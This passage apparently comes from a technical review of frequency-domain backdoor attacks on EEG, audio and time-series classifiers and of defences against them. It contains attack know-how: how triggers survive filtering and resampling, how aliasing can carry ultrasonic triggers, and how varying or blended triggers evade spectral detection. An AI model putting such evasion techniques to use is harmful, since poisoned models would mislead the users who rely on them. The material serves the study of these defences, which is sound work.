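Liu and colleagues preprocessed the poisoned EEG in three ways and trained EEGNet on the preprocessed data. They repeated the tests with a version of the attack whose search had no reward for spacing the frequencies apart. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent. Column headings in quotation marks are the paper's own labels.

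| Task | Frequencies | No preprocessing | "20 Hz low" | "30 Hz high" | "25% down" | Printed average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Spacing rewarded | 53.5 / 85.7 | 51.2 / 82.9 | 46.3 / 89.2 | 51.8 / 90.8 | 87.6 |
| Emotion | No spacing reward | 50.6 / 85.9 | 49.2 / 81.6 | 46.6 / 33.3 | 49.8 / 80.7 | 65.2 |
| Motor imagery | Spacing rewarded | 32.3 / 100.0 | 28.5 / 100.0 | 32.9 / 100.0 | 32.1 / 100.0 | 100.0 |
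| Motor imagery | No spacing reward | 29.8 / 100.0 | 26.4 / 100.0 | 32.2 / 25.0 | 28.4 / 99.0 | 74.6 |
| Epilepsy | Spacing rewarded | 49.7 / 94.4 | 49.2 / 91.4 | 49.4 / 85.6 | 51.6 / 81.8 | 92.0 |
| Epilepsy | No spacing reward | 51.5 / 25.0 | 47.7 / 86.4 | 50.8 / 25.0 | 51.0 / 24.9 | 45.4 |

The text calls the 30 Hz filter "high-stop", so it removes everything above 30 Hz. "20 Hz low" presumably means a filter that removes everything below 20 Hz. If it removed everything above 20 Hz, it would remove everything the 30 Hz filter does and should also have defeated the version without the spacing reward, but that version kept an attack success rate of 81.6% on emotion and 100% on motor imagery.

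The 30 Hz filter gives the clearest result. Without the spacing reward, the ASR fell from 85.9% to 33.3% on emotion and from 100% to 25.0% on motor imagery, exactly what a model that ignores the triggers would score. If enough of the trigger had survived the filter to change some answers, the rates would probably differ from these values. The search had apparently put almost all of the trigger above 30 Hz, where the reward for high frequencies pushes it.

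With the spacing reward, the ASR under the same filter was 89.2% on emotion and 100% on motor imagery. The attack seems to use more frequencies than it needs, since only about three of ten frequencies spaced evenly between 0 and 100 Hz would fall below 30 Hz. In a separate test without filters, reducing the share of altered frequencies from 10% to 5% lowered the ASR from 81.3% to 74.4% on emotion and from 94.4% to 92.3% on epilepsy.

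But a trigger made of only a few frequencies between 20 and 30 Hz would also pass through both filters, so surviving them doesn't require a widely spread trigger. Liu and colleagues don't list which frequencies the search chose. Removing a middle band, or several bands at once, would show how much protection the spreading gives.

The epilepsy results without the spacing reward can't support the same conclusion. The ASR was already at chance before any filtering, so the 25.0% after the 30 Hz filter doesn't show that the filter had any effect. Removing the low frequencies, however, raised the ASR to 86.4%. Slow waves dominate unfiltered EEG and may have masked a weak fast trigger until the filter removed them. That wouldn't explain why a search that rewards a high ASR produced a trigger that didn't work, when random frequencies reached 72.1% on this dataset. A failed training run or a copying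 error could also be responsible.

One of the printed averages is also wrong. The other five match the mean of the three preprocessed results, up to rounding, but for the full attack on epilepsy the printed average is 92.0% and the mean is 86.3%. Preprocessing therefore lowered the attack's result on this dataset by an average of 8 points, not 2. The largest drop, 12.6 points, came after the sampling rate was changed.

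On the emotion task, the full attack lost 3 points under one filter and gained 4 and 5 points in the other two tests. Changes of this size may not mean much, because the paper reports ASRs of 85.7%, 84.9% and 81.3% for the same nominal settings in different experiments. The perfect scores on motor imagery are also weak evidence of robustness, since the classifier had barely learned the task.

The 30 Hz filter barely changed clean accuracy on motor imagery and epilepsy, but lowered it from 53.5% to 46.3% on emotion, evidently because the emotion classifier used some of the signal that the filter removed.

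### What does "25% down" mean?

Liu and colleagues don't define this label. It could mean lowering the sampling rate by 25% or lowering it to 25% of its original value, which would have very different effects:

| Task | Original rate | Nyquist frequency after lowering the rate by 25% | Nyquist frequency after lowering it to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 200 Hz | 75 Hz | 25 Hz |
| Motor imagery | 250 Hz | about 94 Hz | about 31 Hz |
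| Epilepsy | 256 Hz | 96 Hz | 32 Hz |

Lowering the emotion data to 50 Hz with a proper filter would remove everything above 25 Hz, including everything the 30 Hz filter removes. The ASR of the version without the spacing reward should then have dropped to chance, but it was 80.7%. So either the sampling rate fell by only a quarter, or it fell to a quarter of the original without a filter and the trigger survived as an alias. In the second case, EEGNet would have learned the aliased trigger during training, as a model could learn the 10 Hz version of the 40 Hz sinusoid.

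The milder reading, that the rate fell by only a quarter, seems more likely. Clean accuracy on emotion was 51.8% after downsampling and 46.3% after the 30 Hz filter, which suggests that downsampling kept the useful fast activity. This evidence isn't conclusive, because aliasing could also have preserved some of that activity in folded form. If the rate did fall by only a quarter, the test was easy, since it left three quarters of the frequency range intact.

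### Where the trigger enters the pipeline

A typical EEG system records at a high rate, downsamples and filters the signal, cuts it into windows and passes them to the classifier. A trigger that enters at the electrodes must survive all of this processing, while one inserted just before the classifier bypasses it.

In Professor X, Liu and colleagues downsampled the emotion recordings from 1,000 to 200 Hz and applied their 0.3–50 Hz filter before the attack altered any amplitudes. The attack could therefore use frequencies between 50 and 100 Hz that the filter had emptied. If the same changes had been made at the electrodes, the filter would have removed them. The tests in the table partly compensate by filtering again after the poisoning, but the 85.7% without preprocessing applies to an attacker who can access the data after the user's own filter.

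A supplier of training data can meet that condition by publishing recordings that are already filtered. Activating the backdoor later is harder because the attacker has to alter the live signal between the user's filter and the classifier, which may be parts of the same program.

Meng and colleagues intend their pulse attack to enter during acquisition. In the published version, they suggest using electromagnetic interference around the electrodes, much as power lines add a hum. In the preprint, they resampled the P300 data from 2,048 Hz to 128 Hz and applied a 1–40 Hz filter. They resampled the motor-imagery data from 512 Hz to 128 Hz and applied an 8–30 Hz filter.

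The pulses survive because much of their power is in the bands that EEG researchers want to keep. For pulses of height $a$ repeated five times a second, the oscillation at $5m$ Hz has amplitude

$$A_m = \frac{2a}{\pi m}\,\big|\sin(0.1\pi m)\big|$$

About 80% of their total power lies between 1 and 40 Hz, another 10% is a constant offset, and the rest is at higher frequencies. The 8–30 Hz filter removes the offset and keeps a little over half of the total power.

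With the strongest pulses, Meng and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 86.6% for EEGNet on the narrowly filtered motor-imagery data, against 5.0% for a model trained on clean data. An older method that combines spatial filtering with logistic regression reached only 37.5%. All of these rates come from preprocessed recordings. The trigger therefore survived filtering, but without a comparison on raw recordings, we can't tell how much the filter weakened it.

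Average referencing is a preprocessing step that subtracts the mean of all electrodes from each one at every moment. If the attacker adds the same pulse to every electrode, the subtraction removes it completely. If the pulse is on a fraction $p$ of the electrodes, those keep $1-p$ of its height, and the others receive an inverted copy with $p$ of its height. A pulse on 10% of the electrodes therefore keeps 90% of its height there. Using fewer electrodes needn't weaken the attack. On the spelling-error data, EEGNet's ASR was 75.5% with pulses on all electrodes and 95.6% with pulses on 30% of them.

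In the published version, Meng and colleagues tested average referencing directly. They also tested a surface Laplacian, which compares each electrode with its neighbours, and artifact subspace reconstruction, which repairs stretches of signal that look abnormal. In most cases, these methods had little effect on the attack. Artifact subspace reconstruction lowered the attack success rate on the spelling-error data, and all three methods lowered it on the P300 data when the trigger was a chirp, an oscillation whose frequency changes over time.

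Average referencing would probably not remove Professor X's trigger either. The attack alters half of the electrodes, and each change follows the phase of that electrode's own signal, so the changes differ and partly cancel in the average. Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

### A sine wave outside the filter's band

The order of poisoning and filtering can decide whether a single-frequency trigger survives. *Active Poisoning* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) attacked brain-computer interfaces that reuse data from earlier users, testing pulses and a 1 Hz sine wave as triggers. With the sine wave, an EEGNet trained on P300 data with 5% randomly chosen poisoned recordings gave the target answer 94.8% of the time. The paper reports that the sine wave was also effective on two motor-imagery datasets, whose preprocessing keeps only 8 to 30 Hz.

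A 1 Hz sine can't pass through such a filter at any useful strength. Its success on motor imagery therefore suggests that it was added after filtering, or that the filter turned the wave's abrupt start into a brief disturbance that the classifier could detect. The P300 results, however, suggest that the pulses were added before filtering. Their height was only 0.2% of the recording's standard deviation, yet they reached an ASR of 83.2% under the same conditions. As in the earlier pulse attack, a network could hardly learn such a small pulse unless a later filter removed the slow drift.

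These attacks also had to survive a step after the poisoning, in which the victim multiplied each person's recordings by a matrix computed from that person's data, to make recordings comparable across people. The matrix mixes electrodes with the same weights at every frequency, so it can change a trigger's strength at each electrode but can't filter it out by frequency.

### Ultrasonic triggers in audio

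In audio, a 21 kHz tone is an extreme case of a trigger that people can't hear but that downsampling should remove. A recording sampled at 48 kHz can contain this tone because its Nyquist frequency is 24 kHz. Many speech models take audio sampled at 16 kHz, which has a Nyquist frequency of 8 kHz. Proper downsampling from 48 to 16 kHz filters out everything above 8 kHz, including the tone.

Keeping every third sample without a filter would move the tone to 5 kHz, since 21 − 16 = 5. The trigger would survive as a whistle that anyone playing the processed file could hear. A model trained on such files could learn the whistle, and the attacker could later activate the backdoor with the inaudible 21 kHz tone, provided that the live system also downsampled without a filter.

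A system that records directly at 16 kHz normally has a filter before its converter that removes ultrasonic tones. An ultrasonic trigger therefore mainly threatens systems that keep a high sampling rate all the way to the model. For any sensor, a defender can compare the trigger's frequency with the lowest Nyquist frequency between the point where the attacker can act and the classifier.

### Does FreqBack survive a filter?

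Huang and colleagues don't test filtering or resampling. The defences in their paper act on the model or try to reconstruct the trigger. FreqBack adds its trigger just before the classifier, so the usual upstream filters wouldn't affect it, but a filter inserted directly in front of the model would.

An attacker who knew that the data would be filtered could include the filter as a step when optimising the trigger. The gradient would be zero at any frequency that an ideal filter removes, so the trigger would use only the frequencies that get through. An attacker who didn't know about the filter might lose much of the trigger, particularly on short recordings. For example, RacketSports has 15 frequencies above zero, and properly halving its sampling rate would leave seven.

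In the ablation, triggers restricted to low or to high frequencies did almost as well as those of the full method. An attacker who trains the model could therefore apparently avoid either end of the spectrum in advance while losing little effectiveness. But the restricted triggers were not filtered in these experiments, and a filter would also change the clean part of the input.

### The trade-off between stealth and survival

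In Professor X, a trigger at high frequencies is hard to see because EEG is weak there, so the waveform changes little. For the same reason, a user can often filter out those frequencies, and the trigger with them, without losing much, as the motor-imagery and epilepsy results suggest. Liu and colleagues reward the search for both high frequencies and wide spacing. These goals conflict because ten frequencies spaced as widely as possible between 0 and 100 Hz must include at least one near the bottom of the range, where EEG is strong and blending changes the waveform more.

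The conflict is weaker for a trigger that adds a waveform of fixed size. Suppose the background has a typical DFT magnitude of 70 at 5 Hz and 0.7 at 40 Hz, and the trigger adds 10 at one of these frequencies. At 40 Hz the trigger is 14 times the background and may show as a ripple on a smooth curve. At 5 Hz it is a seventh of the background and looks like ordinary variation. The low-frequency trigger is therefore harder to see and harder to filter out, but it is also harder for the model to learn, because the background varies by much more than the trigger adds.

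A defender can safely remove only the frequencies that the task doesn't need, so an attacker does best to place the trigger among those it does need. FreqBack's heatmap may help with this, since it marks the frequencies at which a disturbance raises the model's loss. But a model can also be sensitive to frequencies that carry no useful information, and a defender could filter those out with little loss of clean accuracy. Lowering a filter's cutoff step by step and measuring clean accuracy and ASR at each step would show whether the model has such frequencies. Liu and colleagues come closest to this test, with one cutoff in each direction.

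## Can spectral analysis or other defences expose the trigger?

A spectrum averaged over enough windows can expose a trigger that always uses the same frequency, if the defender knows what clean data look like. FreqBack and Professor X both make triggers that vary from one recording to the next, which weakens this approach. A brief literature search found no frequency-based detector tested on time series. Researchers have instead borrowed defences from image classification. These expose or weaken spectral triggers in some tests, but often reduce accuracy considerably.

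### How many windows does a spectrum need?

In the running example, a clean window of white noise has an average power of 50 at 40 Hz, where power means the squared magnitude of the DFT coefficient. The trigger's coefficient has magnitude 10, so it adds 100 to this average. But the noise power at a single frequency varies widely between windows, and its standard deviation equals its mean. A detector that flags windows with power above 230 at 40 Hz would flag 1% of clean windows and only 20% of triggered ones. If 5% of windows carried the trigger, about half of the flagged windows would be clean.

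Even this assumes the defender knows which frequency to check. If the defender applied a limit with a 1% false-positive rate to each of the 99 frequencies between zero and the Nyquist frequency, 63% of clean windows would exceed at least one limit.

Averaging over the training set works better. Let $P=50$ be the noise power, $Q=100$ the trigger's power and $\rho$ the poisoning rate. Poisoning raises the average power at 40 Hz by $\rho Q$, while the average over $n$ clean windows has a standard deviation of $P/\sqrt n$. The excess reaches $z$ standard deviations when

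$$n=\left(\frac{zP}{\rho Q}\right)^2=\left(\frac{5\times 50}{0.05\times 100}\right)^2=2{,}500$$

for a poisoning rate of 5% and $z=5$. These 2,500 windows would include 125 poisoned ones. Such a large excess leaves room for a strict limit, which the defender needs when checking many frequencies. With a limit at four standard deviations, the test would find this trigger about four times in five and raise a false alarm at any of the 99 frequencies less than 1% of the time.

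The required number of windows rises steeply as the trigger becomes rarer or weaker:

| Poisoning rate | Windows needed, trigger amplitude 0.1 | Windows needed, trigger amplitude 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 625 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| 1% | 62,500 | 1,000,000 |

If the trigger has the same phase in every poisoned window, the defender can average the complex coefficients instead of their power. At 5% poisoning, both methods need 2,500 windows for an amplitude of 0.1, but averaging the coefficients needs only 10,000 for an amplitude of 0.05.

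The emotion dataset's 153,000 windows are more than enough for the power test at a poisoning rate of 5%. RacketSports has only 242 training recordings, so with the same ratio of trigger to noise, the poisoning rate would have to be 16% to produce an excess of five standard deviations.

Labels can make the search easier. Suppose the clean data have four classes of equal size and the attacker gives all poisoned windows the same label. If 5% of all windows are poisoned, then about 17% of the windows in the target class are poisoned, and the defender needs about 720 windows in total instead of 2,500.

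### Varying frequencies, natural spectra and missing baselines

An attacker can weaken the test by varying the frequency across poisoned windows. If the attacker rotates among ten frequencies, each appears in 0.5% of windows, and finding any one of them separately takes 250,000 windows. A defender who knew all ten could add up their power and would need 25,000 windows, but otherwise there are too many possible sets of frequencies to try them all.

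Professor X evades the test differently. It moves an amplitude 80% of the way towards the trigger recording's, which doesn't always add power. If the trigger recording's amplitude is about 7.2, close to the noise's typical 7.1, the average power stays at 50 and the test finds nothing at any sample size.

The blending leaves another trace by making poisoned amplitudes cluster around 7.0. In the same white noise, about 67% of them would fall within 0.65 of that value, compared with 14% of clean amplitudes. At 5% poisoning, a defender counting amplitudes in that range would see an excess of five standard deviations after about 4,100 windows. A test that combined all the altered frequencies and electrodes might need far fewer windows. This calculation assumes white noise and a known clean distribution. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

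Real signals also make the baseline uncertain. Suppose average power at 40 Hz differs between people with a standard deviation of 25, half of its mean. The average over 15 people, the number in the emotion dataset, then has a standard error of $25/\sqrt{15}\approx6.5$. This error is larger than the excess of 5 that the trigger causes at 5% poisoning, and recording more windows from the same people would not reduce it.

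Without trusted clean data, a defender could compare the power at 40 Hz with the power at neighbouring frequencies. In white noise this works almost as well as comparing it with a known baseline, but natural spectra have their own peaks. An EEG often has one near 10 Hz, and mains electricity adds another at 50 or 60 Hz, where a trigger could be mistaken for mains hum. Comparing spectra between classes has a similar weakness, because the classifier may rely on real differences between the classes at the same frequencies.

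The training-set test also doesn't help with a downloaded FreqBack model, because the model comes without the poisoned recordings, and a single live window contains little evidence of the trigger.

### The lack of tested detectors

Image researchers have trained classifiers to recognise triggers from the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the DFT. A similar approach could be applied to sensor data, but its false-alarm rate would depend on how much clean spectra vary between people, devices and activities.

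At least one paper, *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024), by the group behind TSBA, explores backdoor defences for time-series classifiers. Huang and colleagues overlooked it when they wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, such defences were unexplored. Nguyen and colleagues cite it and adapted 13 defences to forecasting, but none of the 13 analyses the frequencies of the input.

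The attacks' designers ran most of the tests described below. They had working implementations, but little reason to tune a defence until it succeeded, because an attack paper looks stronger when defences fail. Huang and colleagues, however, built a defence against their own attack that worked better than the standard version.

### Reconstructing FreqBack's trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2019, needs a trained model and some clean data but no poisoned examples. For each label $t$, the defender looks for a pattern $\Delta$ that sends clean inputs to $t$ and a mask $m$ that determines where the pattern replaces the input:

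$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X\in D}\ell\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot X+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask's values lie between 0 and 1, $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication, and the last term keeps the mask small. Sending every input to a backdoored label should take a much smaller mask than sending every input to an ordinary one. The defender computes an *anomaly index* for each label, which is the distance of its mask's size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. The defender suspects that a label is the target if its mask is smaller than the median and its anomaly index is above 2.

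A trigger search that measures size in the time domain favours short triggers. The sum of absolute values is 1 for the single spike from the earlier example and about 12 for the 40 Hz sinusoid, although they have equal energy. In the frequency domain, the sum is 200 for the spike and 20 for the sinusoid. A search that prefers few changed samples may therefore miss a trigger that consists of few frequencies.

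Huang and colleagues addressed this with an adaptive version, in which an extra term pulls the reconstructed trigger's spectrum towards the model's frequency heatmap. A defender can compute the heatmap from the model and clean data. They tested both versions on models with a single target class, and got the following results for the five classifiers:

| Dataset (classes) | Standard: correct / wrong label / none found | Adaptive: correct / wrong label / none found |
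|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy (4) | 0 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 2 / 2 |
| RacketSports (4) | 2 / 0 / 3 | 4 / 0 / 1 |
| UWave (8) | 1 / 1 / 3 | 5 / 0 / 0 |

Correct detections rose from 3 of 15 to 10 of 15. In the attack, the heatmap term raised the average success rate by only 0.6 points, so the heatmap may be more useful to defenders than to attackers. The standard version found 4 of 15 targets for TSBA, compared with 3 of 15 for FreqBack, so FreqBack's trigger wasn't clearly harder to detect.

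These detections depended on looser thresholds. Huang and colleagues found time-series triggers hard to reconstruct, so they accepted reconstructions that worked on 90% of inputs and lowered the anomaly threshold from 2 to 0.8. With four classes, a threshold of 0.8 is a very weak test. The smallest of four masks always has an anomaly index of at least $1/1.4826\approx0.67$, because the median absolute deviation can't exceed that mask's distance from the median. If the four sizes came from the same normal distribution, the smallest would pass 0.8 more than 80% of the time. This threshold would therefore flag most clean four-class models as backdoored, unless the reconstructions failed altogether. Such failures may explain the cases where the method found nothing.

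The method still has to pick the right label. A random choice would be correct one time in eight on UWave, so five correct answers are unlikely to be luck. But the five models may all have the same target class, and if that class is naturally easy to reach, the method could pick it even without a backdoor. Running the method on clean models would show whether this happens and how often it raises false alarms, but Huang and colleagues report no such control.

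### Removing FreqBack's backdoor

Once a defender has reconstructed a trigger, they can add it to clean recordings, keep the correct labels and fine-tune the model on them. This step, called *unlearning*, teaches the model to ignore the trigger. The table shows results in per cent for the ten models whose target the adaptive version identified, alongside those for the same attack before any defence.

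| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy, before → after | ASR, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy | CNN | 94.6 → 81.8 | 100.0 → 90.5 |
| RacketSports | BiRNN | 88.5 → 67.2 | 100.0 → 91.1 |
| RacketSports | LSTM | 83.6 → 77.1 | 100.0 → 42.2 |
| RacketSports | CNN | 78.7 → 77.1 | 97.8 → 75.6 |
| RacketSports | TCN | 91.8 → 90.2 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| UWave | BiRNN | 86.4 → 79.6 | 100.0 → 95.2 |
| UWave | LSTM | 62.5 → 54.6 | 91.6 → 41.0 |
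| UWave | CNN | 73.9 → 61.4 | 100.0 → 97.6 |
| UWave | TCN | 87.5 → 31.8 | 100.0 → 0.0 |
| UWave | DynamicConv | 77.3 → 61.4 | 94.0 → 33.7 |

The ASR stayed above 90% in half of the cases, while clean accuracy fell by 14 points on average. The defence removed the backdoor completely only for the TCN on UWave, where it also ruined the classifier. The best result is arguably the LSTM on RacketSports, where the ASR fell by 58 points and accuracy by 6.5. Finding the target label is therefore much easier than repairing the model, although a defender who trusts the detection can reject the model instead.

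One likely reason the ASRs remain high is that the reconstruction is a single pattern, while FreqBack computes a new waveform for every recording, so unlearning one pattern needn't affect the others. Huang and colleagues also don't specify whether they computed the test triggers before or after the repair. ASRs from triggers fitted to the repaired model would partly reflect its ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples, which removing a backdoor doesn't fix. An attacker who had released a model also wouldn't normally have access to the user's repaired copy to fit such triggers.

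### Pruning and retuning FreqBack models

Fine-pruning relies on the idea that a backdoor uses neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data. The defender removes these neurons and then fine-tunes the network to recover accuracy. Huang and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons and fine-tuned for ten passes through the training set. For recurrent and self-attention models, they removed individual weights instead. The averages below cover seven datasets and five classifiers.

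| Target labels | Attack | Clean accuracy, before → after | ASR, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | PGD | 76.5 → 64.4 | 82.9 → 56.8 |
| Random | FreqBack | 80.5 → 69.6 | 95.3 → 71.1 |
| Single | TSBA | 76.3 → 66.4 | 95.2 → 53.0 |
| Single | FreqBack | 81.0 → 70.2 | 99.2 → 79.9 |

Fine-pruning weakened FreqBack, but FreqBack still had the highest attack success rate (ASR). Fine-pruning also lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points, which would be a problem for most users. On UWave with a single target, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 51.1%, and the ASR was still 59.0%.

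The intermediate results suggest why the attack is hard to prune away. In both target settings, FreqBack's ASR rose again during fine-tuning on five of the seven datasets. On RacketSports with a single target, it was 80.0% after pruning and 91.6% after fine-tuning. Perhaps pruning damaged features that the trigger and the ordinary task both use, and fine-tuning restored them. This would fit an attack that targets frequencies the model already responds to. However, an ordinary adversarial effect would also grow stronger as the classifier recovered.

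Feature shift tuning, a related repair, resets the network's final layer and then fine-tunes the whole network on a little clean data to move its features away from those of the backdoored model. Huang and colleagues conclude from a plot of their results that FreqBack resists this defence. But they used only 2% of the clean data, for 40 epochs. If they took that share from the training set, it came to four or five recordings on Epilepsy and RacketSports, and seven on UWave, which has eight classes. Seven examples are too few to retrain an eight-class output layer properly, so we learn little from the test about how the method would perform with enough data.

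### Defences against Professor X

Liu and colleagues tested four defences against the Professor X attack and report that none worked. They present most of the results as plots without exact values. The defences failed for different reasons, some of which have little to do with the trigger's frequencies.

Neural Cleanse didn't flag the backdoored models for any of the three tasks. It looks for one label that is unusually easy to reach, but Professor X plants a trigger for every label. If all the masks it reconstructs are small, none is an outlier. The small number of classes also makes the comparison harder. Huang and colleagues used Neural Cleanse only on datasets with more than three classes because earlier work had found it unreliable with fewer, and the emotion task has three. An attack with a separate patch for each class might evade Neural Cleanse too, so Professor X's success isn't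 evidence that spectral triggers are hard to reconstruct.

STRIP checks individual inputs while the model is in use. The defender mixes a suspect input with several clean ones and measures the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions. A robust trigger should keep producing the target answer, so entropy should be low. But Liu and colleagues found similar entropy distributions for clean and triggered EEG.

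This would be expected from the way STRIP blends signals. Professor X's trigger is a set of amplitudes close to particular values, and blending two signals adds their Fourier coefficients as complex numbers. If both have magnitude 7 at some frequency, their sum can have any magnitude from 0 to 14, depending on the phases. Blending therefore scrambles the amplitudes that the model has learned to recognise. A fixed 40 Hz sinusoid would be easier for STRIP to catch because it would remain in the blend at a constant strength.

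Liu and colleagues ran the spectral signature test on EEGNet's internal features and saw no clear separation between the scores of 5,000 clean and 500 triggered windows. The method was designed to detect mislabelled examples, whose content differs from the rest of their class. Professor X's poisoned windows have correct labels, so their content differs less. The direction in which EEG features vary most may also mainly reflect differences between people. The test shows that clean labels and amplitude blending together can evade the method, but not which of the two is responsible.

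When Liu and colleagues fine-pruned EEGNet, its ASR fell only slightly until they had removed about 70% of the neurons. Their version of EEGNet is very small, with 24 convolutional filters, four of them in the last convolutional layer. In such a network, the backdoor and the EEG task probably share most neurons, so few inactive neurons are available to encode the backdoor separately.

### A forecasting version of FreqBack

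Nguyen and colleagues ran the main test by researchers who didn't design the attack. They adapted FreqBack to forecasting as FreqBack-TSF and used it against three forecasting models on road-traffic data. The attacker adds one fixed trigger, derived from frequency analysis, to 30% of the channels at 3% of the time points. The model then learns to predict the attacker's chosen pattern in those channels.

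Forecasts have no classes, so Nguyen and colleagues use the mean absolute error (MAE) instead of the ASR. $\mathrm{MAE}_C$ is the error on clean inputs and should stay low. $\mathrm{MAE}_P$ is the distance between the forecasts for triggered inputs and the attacker's pattern, so a defender wants it to be high. They combine the two in a score that compares each value with that of the undefended model, marked "und":

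$$\mathrm{FDER}=\tfrac12\left[1+\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{\mathrm{MAE}_P^{\mathrm{und}}}{\mathrm{MAE}_P}\right)-\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{\mathrm{MAE}_C^{\mathrm{und}}}{\mathrm{MAE}_C}\right)\right]$$

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. The results for FreqBack-TSF, averaged over the three models, were:

| Defence | When it acts | $\mathrm{MAE}_C$ | $\mathrm{MAE}_P$ | FDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
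| None | – | 17.6 | 14.7 | – |
| Spectral signature | Before training | 18.8 | 14.0 | 0.475 |
| TED | Before training | 18.8 | 14.0 | 0.473 |
| TED++ | Before training | 18.7 | 13.4 | 0.473 |
| ABL | During training | 18.6 | 15.1 | 0.501 |
| ESTI | During training | 18.8 | 14.7 | 0.475 |
| PDB | During training | 19.5 | 26.0 | 0.652 |
| TimeGuard | During training | 17.6 | 57.8 | 0.847 |
| Fine-tuning | After training | 18.8 | 22.5 | 0.641 |
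| Fine-pruning | After training | 19.1 | 23.5 | 0.647 |
| NAD | After training | 18.5 | 20.3 | 0.614 |
| IMS | After training | 18.5 | 14.6 | 0.479 |

The spectral signature method and both versions of TED try to filter out suspicious windows, but all three left the forecasts slightly closer to the attacker's pattern than using no defence. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because when 70% of the channels are clean, those channels dominate any score computed for the whole window. ABL and ESTI look for examples that the model learns unusually fast, but in forecasting, the losses on clean and poisoned windows soon become similar. PDB and the methods based on fine-tuning helped somewhat, but they need data that the defender knows to be clean.

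TimeGuard needs no such data. It assesses each channel in each window separately and starts by training only on the most trustworthy of these channel windows, which must pass two filters. One filter uses a second model, which the defender trains to reconstruct the past from the future. The backdoor links the trigger to a later pattern but needn't create a consistent link in reverse, so a poor reconstruction is suspicious. The other filter removes channel windows that closely resemble many others, because copies of a trigger and its target pattern look alike. Training then gradually admits more data, up to half of the total, selected using both the model's loss and this measure of similarity.

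The similarity filter has a theoretical motivation. Nguyen and colleagues approximate the forecaster by kernel regression, which predicts a weighted average of the training targets and gives more weight to similar inputs. If $T(x)$ is the attacker's target for a triggered input $x$, the distance between the forecast $\hat y(x)$ and the target satisfies

$$\lVert\hat y(x)-T(x)\rVert_2\le\frac{N_{\mathrm{bg}}\,M\,\varepsilon}{N_{\mathrm p}\,e^{-\gamma\sigma_p^2}}+L_T\,\sigma_p$$

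There are $N_{\mathrm p}$ poisoned and $N_{\mathrm{bg}}$ clean training windows, and $\sigma_p$ is the root-mean-square distance from $x$ to the poisoned ones. $M$ limits how far clean targets lie from the attacker's, $\varepsilon$ is the greatest similarity between $x$ and a clean window, $\gamma$ sets how fast similarity falls with distance, and $L_T$ limits how quickly the attacker's target changes with the input. A smaller $\sigma_p$ lowers the bound, which guarantees a more effective backdoor when triggers are tightly clustered. Because this is only an upper bound, it doesn't prove that varied triggers must fail.

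The similarity filter is well suited to FreqBack-TSF because that attack's trigger is fixed. The original FreqBack's triggers vary, so they might form a looser cluster. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attacker who avoids similar triggers, but they based it on BackTime, not FreqBack. With this attacker, TimeGuard's score against BackTime fell from 0.808 to 0.744.

The traffic windows contain only 12 time steps and therefore six frequencies above zero, which leaves little room for a finely tuned spectral trigger. $\mathrm{MAE}_P$ measures how far the forecasts moved from the attacker's pattern, but it doesn't show whether they became correct. A fully repaired model would have a finite $\mathrm{MAE}_P$ that depends on the pattern, and exceeding that value would not be a further improvement.

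Detectors that inspect live inputs did poorly in the same study. In the main results, Nguyen and colleagues tested three of them against BackTime and a fixed random trigger, but not against FreqBack-TSF. The best detector averaged 0.551 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. STRIP took 278 seconds to check 200 windows of traffic data, which the forecasting models alone processed in 2.5 seconds.

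### Shapley-based pruning for EEG

The largest reductions in a spectral trigger's success come from a defence for brain-computer interfaces. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *Multi-Scale Shapley Adaptation Pruning*, estimate how much each part of a network contributes to the backdoor and remove the weights with the largest estimated contributions. They use the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. If $N$ is the set of all neurons and $v(S)$ is the ASR with only the neurons in $S$ active, neuron $i$ receives

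$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

which is its average effect on the ASR over all orders in which the neurons could be switched on. Suppose that either of two neurons alone produces an ASR of 90%, and that both together also produce 90%. Removing just one would have no effect, so a simpler test might clear both. The Shapley value assigns each of them 45 points.

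Computing exact Shapley values is impossible for a real network because the number of subsets doubles with each neuron. Li and colleagues instead divide the network into 4 regions, then into 16, and compute Shapley values at both scales. They multiply these values by each weight to estimate its contribution to the backdoor. They then remove the highest-scoring weights and fine-tune the rest, repeating with more weights until a combined measure of loss, attack success rate and accuracy is satisfactory.

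One of the three attacks they tested is Spatialspectral-Backdoor, which changes the amplitude at a chosen frequency and its mirror image and keeps the phase. The results on two-class motor-imagery data were as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy, before → after | ASR, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 5 | 89.6 → 82.2 | 86.0 → 10.3 |
| EEGNet | 10 | 89.6 → 80.0 | 89.7 → 11.4 |
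| EEGNet | 15 | 89.6 → 79.5 | 93.2 → 19.3 |
| EEGNet | 20 | 89.6 → 78.4 | 99.3 → 25.7 |
| ShallowConvNet | 5 | 86.9 → 84.4 | 84.9 → 9.7 |
| ShallowConvNet | 10 | 86.9 → 80.0 | 89.0 → 12.1 |
| ShallowConvNet | 15 | 86.9 → 77.3 | 95.8 → 17.7 |
| ShallowConvNet | 20 | 86.9 → 72.5 | 99.4 → 21.6 |

Pruning reduced the spectral trigger's average attack success rate (ASR) from 92% to 16%. It left an ASR of 11% for narrow pulses, so the spectral trigger was only slightly harder to remove. Clean accuracy was 9 points lower after pruning, but the comparison was with a model trained on clean data, so some of the loss may be due to the poisoning rather than the pruning.

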